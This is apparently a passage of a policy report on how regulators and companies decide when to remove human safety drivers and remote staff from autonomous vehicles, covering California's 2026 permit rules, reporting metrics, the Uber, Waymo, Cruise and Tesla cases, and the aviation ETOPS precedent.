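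CPUC has so far asked for written procedures. In May 2026, while reviewing Waymo's plan to expand in California, CPUC staff asked for more information about how the company protects riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its response teams, how it limits disruption and how it communicates with riders. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) found that this answered the request and approved the expansion on 14 August, six weeks after the Fourth of July stoppage. The decision does not mention any test of whether Waymo's staff could handle a surge.

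A tabletop exercise can show whether managers know whom to call and when to suspend service, but it does not test whether agents can handle many requests at once. To test that, the company could send a burst of simulated requests to a team of the size it plans to keep, while other staff take calls from emergency services. Some trials should cut off part of the network or a control room. The regulator should look at the longest waits for cars in live traffic lanes, since an average could hide a long wait that blocked an ambulance.

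The test would also show how much the cars must do without help. If the regulator allowed a wait of at most five minutes, the 14 agents in the example could answer only 70 cars in that time. The company would have to show that the other 930 could drive on safely or get out of the way without an answer.

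## What do laws require before the human may leave a driverless car?

In California, a company may remove the safety driver only after its cars have driven themselves for a set number of miles and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has reviewed its safety argument. These conditions date from 28 April 2026, when the DMV adopted its biggest revision of the rules since 2018. The revision also allowed driverless trucks on the state's roads, though the legislature had twice voted to keep them under human supervision.

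### Three permits in a fixed order

Under California's April 2026 regulations, a company first needs a permit to test with a safety driver, then one to test without one, and finally one for deployment, meaning regular operation outside a test programme. The earlier rules did not require this progression, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

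For the first permit, California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires tests under controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads, $5 million of financial cover, and qualified safety drivers, but no miles on public roads. Each driver must have held a licence for three years and have no drink- or drug-driving conviction in the past ten years. Members of the public may ride in test vehicles, but the company may not charge them.

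The mileage minimums apply to the later steps. Those for deployment come from California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Step | Light vehicles | Heavy vehicles (10,001 pounds or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Start driverless testing | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 500,000 miles with a safety driver |
| Start driverless deployment | Another 50,000 miles without one | Another 500,000 miles without one |
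| Expand driverless testing | 25,000 miles with a safety driver | 250,000 miles with a safety driver |
| Expand deployment | 25,000 miles, with or without one | 250,000 miles, with or without one |

The miles count only if the vehicle drove itself on public roads throughout its operational design domain, meaning the places, road types, weather and hours it is built for. Truck companies may drive up to 400,000 of each 500,000 miles in other states if they report the results to California. The law firm Covington calculates that before driverless deployment, a light vehicle must drive at least 100,000 miles and a heavy one at least a million, with at least 200,000 of them in California. Vehicles that cannot exceed 25 miles per hour need only 10,000 miles at each step.

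Seven kinds of change count as an expansion, including new areas, new hours, new types of road and a new vehicle model. A company that tests without drivers in the daytime and wants to add night testing must therefore bring back safety drivers for 25,000 miles. This is a sensible use of an exposure trigger, because a good daytime record is weak evidence of safe driving at night.

For deployed cars, the list does not include new software, a larger fleet or fewer remote staff. A company must tell the DMV about changes to its remote assistants within ten business days, but it does not have to drive more miles or wait for approval. It could therefore double the number of cars per assistant without taking a new test.

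### What 50,000 miles can show

If a light vehicle drives the minimum 50,000 miles without a given event, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence only that the event happens less than once per 16,700 miles. For a heavy truck, 500,000 miles without the event lower that limit to one per 167,000. Neither distance is close to enough to show that a vehicle is as safe as a human driver. RAND calculated that a car would need 1.6 million crash-free miles, 32 times the light-vehicle minimum, to show that it matches the human rate of reported crashes.

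In San Francisco, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the streets where Waymo operates. An autonomous car exactly as dangerous as those drivers would have a 71 percent chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. A car three times as dangerous would still have a 37 percent chance, and one ten times as dangerous about 3.5 percent. A safety driver would prevent some crashes, so a dangerous car's real chance of passing the test would be higher than these figures.

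Driving the minimum distance is better for finding common faults. Engineers should see a mistake that happens once per 5,000 miles about ten times. A mistake that happens once per 20,000 miles has an 8 percent chance of never appearing, and one that happens once per 100,000 miles has a 61 percent chance.

The requirement therefore works as an entry check. It prevents a new company from going straight from a test track to testing without a driver, and it gives the DMV data to review. In June 2026, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, 36 companies had permits to test with a driver and six had received permits to test without one, so the check will mostly matter for the other 30. Five test cars that each cover 100 miles a day would need 100 days to drive the required distance. At the four million miles a week Waymo reported in February 2026, its whole fleet covers the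 same distance in about two hours.

The rules also set no limit on the number of system failures while the minimum is being met. They let the DMV decide how many are too many.

### How the DMV decides

Each application must describe the company's safety case, which must cover 14 subjects, from cybersecurity and maintenance to how passengers might misuse the car. If the company plans to run cars without a driver, it must also explain what makes a car request remote assistance, how quickly staff respond, how long signals take to travel, and how it has tested the system with those delays. The company must describe how it tests its plans for incidents, for example through simulations or tabletop exercises. The rules do not require it to show that its staff could handle a surge like the one during San Francisco's power cut.

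California's DMV receives a description of the evidence, but not automatically the evidence itself. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the full material may be "highly technical and voluminous" and that no single safety standard covers automated driving systems. The agency may consult outside experts and ask for more information, but a reviewer who relies mainly on the company's account may find it hard to notice what the company left out.

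The DMV may approve deployment only if it is satisfied that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. This is a performance trigger because the decision depends on test results and a reviewed argument. The rules do not define unreasonable risk, as Covington points out, so a company cannot know in advance which crash rate would pass. The text would allow the DMV to approve a car that is as safe as an average driver or to insist on one that is much safer.

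Manufacturers objected that the required safety case goes further than the usual industry definition, and that outside reviewers might see confidential information. The DMV kept the requirement and said contracts with the reviewers would protect confidentiality. This differs considerably from federal practice, where the US road safety agency NHTSA has for nearly a decade only encouraged companies to publish voluntary self-assessments, which it neither approves nor comments on. Most companies have responded with general descriptions of their products.

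### Rules for the staff who remain

Once the safety driver has left, California regulates the people who support the car remotely. Remote drivers need a DMV permit, a good driving record and three years of holding a licence. Remote assistants need a valid driver's licence, and training and certification for each type of request they handle. The DMV told the California Assembly Transportation Committee that a foreign licence counts as valid. Waymo's agents in the Philippines may therefore continue to advise cars in California.

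The rules set no maximum number of vehicles per assistant. Instead, the company must describe how it decides how many assistants to have available. This avoids the weaknesses of a fixed ratio, but the rules set no limit on how long a car may wait for an answer or how many answers may be wrong. The DMV therefore has no stated standard for judging the company's method.

Emergency services get a firmer guarantee than they had during San Francisco's power cut. From 1 July 2026, companies with light driverless vehicles must certify that they have enough staff on a dedicated telephone line to answer calls within 30 seconds. When an emergency official asks for vehicles to leave or avoid an area, the company must also direct them to do so within two minutes of the request.

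A company must explain how it will prevent fatigue among its remote drivers, but the section on remote assistants has no such requirement. Remote drivers of heavy trucks must also follow the working-hour limits for truck drivers, which allow 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour shift. Other remote staff have no similar limit.

### Putting a person back in the car

Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's robotaxis blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the agency had to get the company to agree to halve its fleet. The new rules let the DMV order such a cut, restrict the areas, weather or hours of operation, or require a test driver or other staff in the vehicle.

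The DMV had already required a company to bring back safety drivers in one case. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign after a small rounding error shut down its driving system. The agency took away the company's driverless permit, and by late 2022 it had let Pony.ai resume testing with a safety driver. The new rules make this step a regular option.

The DMV normally gives 15 days' notice before restricting or revoking a testing permit and 30 days' notice for a deployment permit, but it can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. It lifts a restriction only once the company has submitted data on how it corrected the problem and the DMV is satisfied with that data, rather than after a set period.

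The rules schedule reviews only for testing permits, which expire after two years unless the DMV renews them. A deployment permit remains valid until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up, even though deployment is the stage with the least supervision and usually the most traffic. If a deployed fleet slowly got worse without causing an obvious crisis, the DMV would have no set date by which it had to reconsider the permit.

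### Why California stopped counting takeovers

California used to collect yearly reports of disengagements, or takeovers. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, companies had to report a disengagement if the technology failed or if safe operation required the driver to take control. Reporters and investors could easily compare companies by miles per disengagement, but the companies could strongly influence the count.

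The second condition required a judgement. Suppose a safety driver brakes for a cyclist whom the car might have avoided anyway. A cautious company would report the takeover, while a competitor with identical cars might decide that safety had not required it and look better for not reporting it. A company could also improve its score by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous.

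In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV describes the old duty as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, which is much broader than the committee's definition. If public bodies in the same state disagree about what counted, companies probably disagreed too.

The California DMV dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Its earlier *Proposed Regulatory Text Article 3.8* (2025) would still have required some applicants to submit a summary of disengagements, but commenters argued that routine takeovers would hide the serious ones. The final rules replace the disengagement count with several monthly reports.

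| Report | What a company must include | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Takeovers by a safety driver after a malfunction that prevents reliable driving | Bad decisions by a system that is working as designed |
| Immobilisations | Stops in a traffic lane after which someone must retrieve or drive the car | Long stops after which the car drives on by itself |
| Hard braking in tests | Speed falls by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 m/s² for half a second or longer | Roads with limits below 35 miles per hour |
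| Miles travelled | Distance in autonomous mode | How difficult the driving was |

The hard-braking report is the hardest to manipulate because it depends on measured speeds rather than opinion. It also covers a known weakness of automated cars. The committee cites an analysis in the journal *Accident Analysis & Prevention* finding that 58 percent of automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Companies must report what the car identified as its reason for braking, including when it identified none. But the report excludes slower city streets, where robotaxis do much of their driving.

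During the December power cut, fewer than 64 of Waymo's 1,593 long stops would have counted as immobilisations under the definition in the rules, however long the others blocked the street, because most of the stopped cars eventually drove on by themselves. The DMV may apply the definition more broadly, since the report has an entry for cars that moved after a remote assistant's command.

In the system-failure report, a company must include any takeover that follows a malfunction, even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened without it. But the company decides what counts as a malfunction, and many important takeovers may not qualify. For example, if a car misjudges a gap in traffic while its sensors and computers work normally, and the driver prevents a crash, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned.

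These prevented mistakes are the most useful evidence for deciding whether the driver can leave, so the new report may be worse for that purpose than the one it replaces. It would be better to record every takeover and have an independent reviewer judge a random sample. The reviewer could apply the same definition to every company and estimate how many crashes the drivers had prevented.

None of the new reports includes the number of requests for remote assistance or the number of wrong answers to them. California's regular reporting therefore still omits the intervention rates that seven companies refused to give Senator Markey.

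Police officers provide some evidence from outside the companies. Since July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance. After a traffic stop, however, the officer leaves the notice in the car, and the DMV relies on the company to forward it within 72 hours. The committee notes that the rules set no specific penalty for a notice.

### Dates that do not remove anyone

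California's rules contain several dates and waiting periods, but none is a calendar trigger. Most of the new reporting duties began 120 days after the rules took effect. The DMV must wait 30 days after a public notice before it approves driverless deployment. If the 30 days pass and the DMV hasn't approved the application, the company still has no permit. The wait gives other people time to respond, which is useful because much of the information in the application comes from the company.

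Robotaxi companies also need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Covington notes that the DMV's new rules do not change the commission's requirements.

### The bill to keep drivers in trucks

A 2023 California bill, AB 316, would have given dates a much larger role. It would have banned automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more from public roads, for both testing and commercial use, "without a human safety operator physically present in the autonomous vehicle". The DMV would have had to report to lawmakers by "January 1, 2029, or 5 years after commencement of testing, whichever occurs later", if the legislature funded the report.

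According to Smart Cities Dive, AB 316 would have required an oversight hearing after the report, then another year's wait before the DMV could issue a driverless permit. Lawmakers and the governor would also have had to approve driverless operation. Without their approval, the operator would have stayed in the truck indefinitely, so AB 316 was not a purely calendar-based rule.

Transport Topics' *Driverless Trucks Face Regulatory Opposition in California* describes the bill as requiring a driver for at least five years. The quoted condition sets only the latest date for the report, so the DMV could have reported sooner. But the "whichever occurs later" clause could also have made the wait much longer, because California did not accept applications to test heavy trucks until April 2026. If testing had begun then under AB 316, the report would have been due in 2031, and the extra year would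 have pushed the first driverless permit to 2032 unless the DMV had finished early.

The Assembly approved the bill by 54 votes to 4. Its sponsor, Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, pointed to malfunctions among the lighter driverless cars already on California's roads. The DMV had originally excluded heavy vehicles because they can do far more damage in a collision.

The Teamsters, the main truck drivers' union, supported the bill to protect both jobs and road safety. One of its California leaders said in The Signal's *Bills of 2023 Newsom vetoes bill to regulate driverless trucks* (2023) that "the public should not be treated as a lab rat" by companies testing their technology. The DMV's report under the bill would have covered employment as well as safety, so lawmakers could have kept drivers in trucks that the DMV considered safe. Transport Topics identified this as the centre of the debate.

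Manufacturers and business groups replied that the bill was premature, because California had not yet allowed anyone to test a large driverless truck. They also argued that driverless trucks had caused no fatal crashes in states such as Arizona, Texas and Arkansas. That was weak evidence, because the trucks' record was limited and RAND's test for deaths requires about 275 million miles of driving.

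Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 316 on 22 September 2023. His office's *AB 316 Veto Message* (2023) called the bill unnecessary because existing law gave the state enough authority to create suitable rules. The DMV had also opposed the bill. In Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*, Teamsters president Sean O'Brien accused Newsom of giving away jobs "in the dead of night", while the head of the American Trucking Associations welcomed the veto and has argued that automated trucks will not displace drivers.

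Lawmakers tried again the next year. California Air Resources Board's *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)* (2024) shows almost the same condition, with the first date, the deadline for a report, moved from 2029 to 2030. The condition includes no explanation for the change, which followed the legislative calendar rather than new evidence about the trucks.

Because both bills banned driverless testing, every autonomous truck in California would have had a person on board during the waiting period. Lawmakers would also have had to judge driverless trucks from supervised trips, or from results in states with different roads and reporting rules. The DMV's 2026 rules require 500,000 supervised miles and then another 500,000 without a driver, which provides evidence from driverless trips before commercial use begins. However, the public shares the road with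 driverless trucks during the second 500,000 miles, when that evidence is still limited.

The bills' supporters had a better argument for letting the legislature decide. The DMV judges whether a truck poses an unreasonable risk, but its rules do not cover the effect on people who drive trucks for a living. Legislators can weigh that effect openly, and they do not need a fixed date to do so. They would be more honest if they stated in the law how much job loss was acceptable than if they relied on a safety report.

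The dispute has continued since the new rules took effect. Kodiak, a driverless truck developer, said in Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* that the rules allow innovation while ensuring strong state oversight. The California Teamsters have vowed legal action against the rules, according to Covington. Covington also warns that some of the design requirements may conflict with federal law. In Congress, the proposed SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would set federal safety standards for automated vehicles, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*.

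## How have companies decided to take the human out of the car?

A permit allows a company to remove the person from its cars, but the company chooses when to apply, and some states have required very little. When Uber tested its cars in Arizona in 2017, the state did not require an application. Companies have therefore made much of the decision themselves. Uber removed one of its two test operators, Waymo and Tesla removed the last person from the car, and Cruise rapidly expanded a service that was already driverless.

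### Uber's second operator

Uber's self-driving division originally put two people in each test car. One sat at the wheel, watched the road and was ready to take over. The other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person at the wheel. Uber told the NTSB that the change was an operational decision that let it run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person. A press article in the AI Incident Database also links the change to Uber's growing ambition to accumulate test miles.

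Neither reason is evidence of how well one person can watch the road. Uber also had signs that operators' attention was a problem. Its managers rarely looked at videos from the cameras in its cars, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. The company retrained nine and dismissed the other nine.

On the night of 18 March 2018, about five months after the change, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to then hold back hard braking for one second, in case of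 a false alarm, and to rely on the operator. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which had been streaming a television show for the whole trip.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It lists contributing factors that include Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with "automation complacency", the tendency to watch a reliable system less carefully.

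The NTSB also concluded that removing the second operator took away a safeguard and gave the remaining operator more to do. A second person might not have prevented this crash, because the second operator's job involved looking at a laptop. But a colleague's presence would probably have discouraged the operator at the wheel from streaming a television show.

Heavy use had not made the arrangement safe. Uber's fleet had driven the test route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed the loop 73 times. If each of the fleet's trips covered the full 11.2-mile loop, the total is about 560,000 miles, or 11 times the minimum California now requires before a light vehicle can start driverless testing.

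Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour, with two people in every car and a camera that sounded an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds. According to NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, nobody could spend more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat. Uber answered its critics mainly with these changes, but it also promised to publish more safety information (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*).

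### Waymo's readiness reviews

Waymo has described its decision process in much more detail. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company commits to entering new places and conditions when its safety methods show that it is ready. The goal is to avoid "unreasonable risk", a phrase California's rules also use.

Waymo says it reviews the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the operations that support it for every new release. Staff break down the possible hazards, set acceptance criteria and check the evidence against them. In collision-avoidance tests, for example, they compare the software with a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the danger, a higher standard than the average driver. Waymo then uses its safety case to assess whether the review process itself is appropriate.

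Waymo's trigger is based on performance, but the company itself sets the criteria, collects the evidence and makes the decision. Outsiders can judge the method from Waymo's descriptions, but they can't tell whether a particular release passed easily or barely.

Waymo also published the method after it had begun removing human drivers. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo made its first driverless trip on public roads in 2015 and by 2020 was expanding its driverless service around Phoenix. A trained operator was at the wheel for most of the 20 million miles it had driven by then.

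In a new city, Waymo usually starts with a specialist at the wheel, then carries its own employees with no one driving, and finally opens the service to the public. The employees' rides show how the cars perform without a driver before customers take any risk, but pedestrians and other drivers share the road with the cars from the first trip.

The later crash record is the best available check on these decisions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an early comparison, which found that Waymo's cars had 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 7.1 million driverless miles. By June 2026, they had driven 38 times as far, and the reduction was 82 percent. The comparison methods have changed somewhat, but the similar result suggests that Waymo has not expanded faster than its software could handle.

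The reduction varies greatly by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169 for human drivers. Front-to-rear crashes account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the total expected for human drivers. Waymo does not publish who was at fault, so the totals do not show how often other drivers ran into its cars or how often unexpected braking contributed.

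The human benchmark is also uncertain. Waymo adjusts the human injury-crash rate upward because people fail to report an estimated 32 percent of these crashes, and it acknowledges that this national estimate may not fit the cities where it operates. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent. The benchmark does not account for the time of day, and it includes drunk drivers and people in old cars.

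Insurance claims are partial evidence against the objection about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90 percent fewer than for people driving recent models. The insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so the findings are not fully independent.

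Critics have also objected that Waymo's cars often travel empty, so there is nobody inside to hurt. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82 percent. Airbags deploy whether or not the car has passengers. Another complaint is that the cars stop unexpectedly in the road, and Waymo replies that its data include any collision with a stopped car. This is a fair answer about crashes, but the comparison leaves out cases where a car blocks an ambulance without touching anything.

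### Cruise's expansion and suspension

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, had removed its safety drivers before 2023 and was trying to grow. It had reported fewer collisions over its first million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. In August 2023, the CPUC allowed it to charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. Shortly afterward, Cruise agreed to halve its fleet.

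On 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, so it tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The software also failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane, according to the findings, which Cruise published. A good crash rate could hardly have ruled out this fault, because it mattered only after a very unusual collision.

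The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, the company had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review what had happened. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC, draws on interviews with 88 current and former employees and contractors and on more than 205,000 documents.

Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise planned to show a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". Poor internet connections probably kept officials at three of the meetings from seeing the video clearly, but Cruise's staff did not describe the dragging aloud. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. They did not find that the evidence established intent to mislead.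 Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours of their meeting, which supports that conclusion.

The pressure the review describes came from news coverage. Cruise's leaders were "fixated" on correcting reports that their car, not the Nissan, had caused the accident. Even after they had the full video, they kept giving journalists an incomplete account.

The review does not establish whether Cruise expanded too quickly because of commercial pressure, including any pressure to satisfy its owner, GM. Quinn Emanuel did not assess the safety of the cars or the company's operations, and it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the report also leaves out GM's internal discussions, although GM was one of the law firm's clients.

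Cruise accepted the conclusions, apologised and promised to carry out every recommendation, but maintained that its car could not have avoided the initial impact. It paused all driving nationwide and recalled its software, and its chief executive left. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that it also laid off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff. According to Fortune (2024), the company offered to pay $75,000 over allegations of a cover-up, which could have brought a fine of $1.5 million. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

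### Tesla's announced dates

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car as a safety monitor. That October, its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors he expected to remove safety drivers from large parts of the city by the end of the year. His forecast included a date and a place, but no result the cars had to achieve first.

Monitors were still on board during public rides when the year ended. In January 2026, a few weeks after the date he had given, Musk announced that Tesla had begun removing them, but this applied to only part of the fleet. Signs that the whole Austin service was driverless took another seven months to appear, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026). The evidence came from Robotaxi Tracker, a website that follows the fleet, rather than from Tesla. Bonk (2026) was similarly cautious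 in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

Tesla mainly answers doubts about safety by citing its record so far. In July 2026, its head of AI told investors that the robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles, meaning miles with nobody in the car monitoring it, with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*).

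This is weak evidence, even if "notable" covers every crash with an injury. On the Austin streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have a 29 percent chance of covering 380,000 miles without an injury crash, compared with 82 percent for a fleet as safe as Waymo's in Austin. A clean record over this distance is therefore only slight evidence that a fleet is as safe as Waymo's rather than as dangerous as human drivers.

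On 3 September, Tesla announced that its Robotaxis had driven more than one million unsupervised miles. Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, calls this a sharp increase over six weeks, and James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reports rapid expansion beyond Austin. The fleet averaged about 14,000 miles a day over those six weeks, compared with about 2,000 a day in the first half of the year. A million miles without an injury crash would be just enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the cars were no worse than Austin's human drivers. Showing the same for serious injuries would take nearly 18 million miles without a serious injury.

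The distance driven cannot support either conclusion without a crash count, and "notable" is Tesla's own word. Tesla must report its crashes to NHTSA under the same order as Waymo, so a fair comparison would use those reports and apply Waymo's definitions of injury and airbag crashes to both fleets.

### What four cases can support

| Company | What changed | Stated basis | Evidence published beforehand | What followed |
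|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2017 | One test operator instead of two | Simpler note-taking, more test cars | No test of solo operators in the NTSB's account | A death after five months, then a return to two operators |
| Waymo, from 2015 | Nobody at the wheel | Internal readiness review | Full method published only in 2020 | 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers |
| Cruise, 2023 | Wider driverless service | State permission | Favourable comparison over a million miles | Suspension after two months |
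| Tesla, 2026 | No safety monitor | Musk's forecasts and announcements | No stated result that the cars had to achieve | A million miles in about seven months |

Waymo has the clearest performance-based process and the best-documented results, but four cases are too few to establish that the process caused the results. Waymo began testing in 2009, six years before Uber founded its self-driving division, and the companies used different software in different places. Cruise and Waymo needed permission from the same two California agencies, but only Cruise lost its permits, so formal review by regulators was not enough to distinguish the two companies in advance.

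None of these is a purely calendar-based trigger either. A company may announce December because its engineers expect the cars to be ready by then, in which case the date follows from the evidence. Tesla's delay suggests that something other than the date controlled the removal, since a calendar rule would have taken the monitors out on time. The cause could have been a disappointing safety result, but it could also have been a shortage of vehicles or an unfinished feature. Tesla could have made the reason clearer by publishing, along with the date, what results would delay the removal.

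All four companies largely controlled the evidence and stood to gain from a favourable reading of it. Uber had cameras that could have revealed its operators' inattention but seldom checked the footage. More than 100 Cruise employees had information that did not clearly reach the DMV. Waymo's crash comparison is easier to trust because NHTSA requires a report of every crash with an alleged injury, and Waymo publishes the case numbers so other researchers can repeat the count.

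That check begins only after the person has left the car. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended earlier checks. It asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from companies testing on public roads and to evaluate them, and it asked Arizona to have experts review each application before granting a permit. NHTSA (2020) replied in March 2020, but its self-assessments have remained voluntary.

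Outside review takes time, and the delay can lead to avoidable deaths if the cars are already safer than human drivers. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. This argument applies only once someone has shown that the cars are safer.

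## How do aviation, driver licensing and medical training combine time with performance?

Airlines, new drivers and junior doctors all gain freedom in stages, usually after a waiting period and some check on their performance. The record is clearest in aviation, where other evidence has gradually replaced much of the waiting. The best studies of how waiting affects accidents come from driver licensing, while medical educators have tried promoting trainees as soon as they are ready.

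### Twin-engine airliners

A two-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but it should then land soon in case that one fails too. From 1953, US rules kept two-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, at one-engine speed, unless the FAA authorised otherwise. Since 1985, the FAA has allowed longer distances under a programme called ETOPS, originally short for extended-range operation with two-engine airplanes. ETOPS relaxes a safety margin rather than human supervision, but regulators also had to decide how much evidence to require at each step.

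FAA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985), the first guidance, set the limit at 120 minutes. An airline normally needed 12 consecutive months of experience with the particular combination of aircraft and engine. The FAA would also normally assess a combination's reliability only after the airlines flying it had together accumulated 250,000 engine-hours.

Under the 1985 guidance, FAA specialists judged whether independent failures would stop both engines no more than once per 100 million hours. The guidance set no maximum rate of engine shutdowns. FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), which proposed turning the guidance into regulations, says the agency's approach was to "fix all problems" found in service. A 1988 revision of the guidance added numerical limits and a 180-minute approval.

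| Approval | Airline's experience | Worldwide experience | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes, 1985 | 12 months with the aircraft and engine | 250,000 engine-hours | No fixed number |
| 120 minutes, from 1988 | 12 months with the aircraft and engine | 250,000 engine-hours | About 0.05 |
| 180 minutes, from 1988 | Another 12 months of 120-minute flights | 250,000 engine-hours | About 0.02 |

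ETOPS therefore combined a calendar condition, an exposure condition and a performance condition. The required number of months was a proxy for operating experience, so the FAA could shorten it for an airline with long experience of a related engine. The FAA could also lengthen it if the aircraft had made unusually few takeoffs or had not yet gone through heavy maintenance.

The shutdown limits are useful because engineers can measure them. At the 120-minute limit, an engine shuts down once per 20,000 hours, so 250,000 hours would include about 12 shutdowns. Losing both engines is too rare to measure this way, but engineers can estimate it. The chance that one of the two engines fails in a given hour is 2 × 0.00005, or 1 in 10,000. The chance that the other then fails during a two-hour diversion is also 2 × 0.00005. If the failures are independent, both engines fail once per 100 million hours,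 which matches the 1985 target.

At the 180-minute limit, the same calculation gives about one double failure per 400 million hours. The risk is lower despite the longer diversion because the limit on engine shutdowns is stricter. Regulators of driverless cars can't do a similar calculation, because nobody knows how to derive the rate of fatal crashes from the rate of near misses.

In its 2003 proposal, the FAA used a similar model, in which risk depends on the length of the route, the average distance to an airport and the square of the shutdown rate. Halving the shutdown rate lets the average diversion distance quadruple at the same risk. The agency proposed a limit of 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for flights beyond 180 minutes, which the ETOPS fleet was already meeting.

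### How an airline could lose its approval

Under the 1985 guidance, FAA offices were to keep monitoring reliability after approval. If it fell below an acceptable level, the office had to either make sure the airline fixed the problem promptly or withdraw the authorisation. The 2003 proposal also included the option of reducing the permitted diversion time.

The FAA did not automatically penalize an airline for a high shutdown rate, partly because small fleets produce unstable rates. If an airline flies five twin-engine aircraft for 4,000 hours each in a year, a single shutdown in those 40,000 engine-hours gives a rate of 0.025 per 1,000 engine-hours. That is above the 180-minute limit, but it could be bad luck. The FAA therefore looked for the cause. If poor maintenance was responsible, it could act against the airline. If the engine's design was at fault, every airline using that engine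 had the same problem.

In April 2018, the FAA cut the limit for some Boeing 787s with Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines from 330 minutes to 140 because of a design fault (AIN, 2018). At certain high-thrust settings, airflow made some compressor blades vibrate at their natural frequency (FAA, 2019). According to the order, on the US Department of Transportation's website, if one engine stopped, the other would have to run at high thrust for hours and might fail before the aircraft could land.

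The shutdown rate from ordinary flights would be poor evidence about this danger, because engines rarely run that hard for so long. Because engineers had explained the failures, the FAA could reduce the limit without waiting for the worldwide shutdown rate to rise or for an aircraft to lose both engines.

### How Boeing replaced waiting with testing

A new aircraft has no service record, so under the original system it could not fly long ocean routes at first. Boeing wanted its 777 to fly them from the start. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) let Boeing apply without the usual service experience and set out what the company had to do instead.

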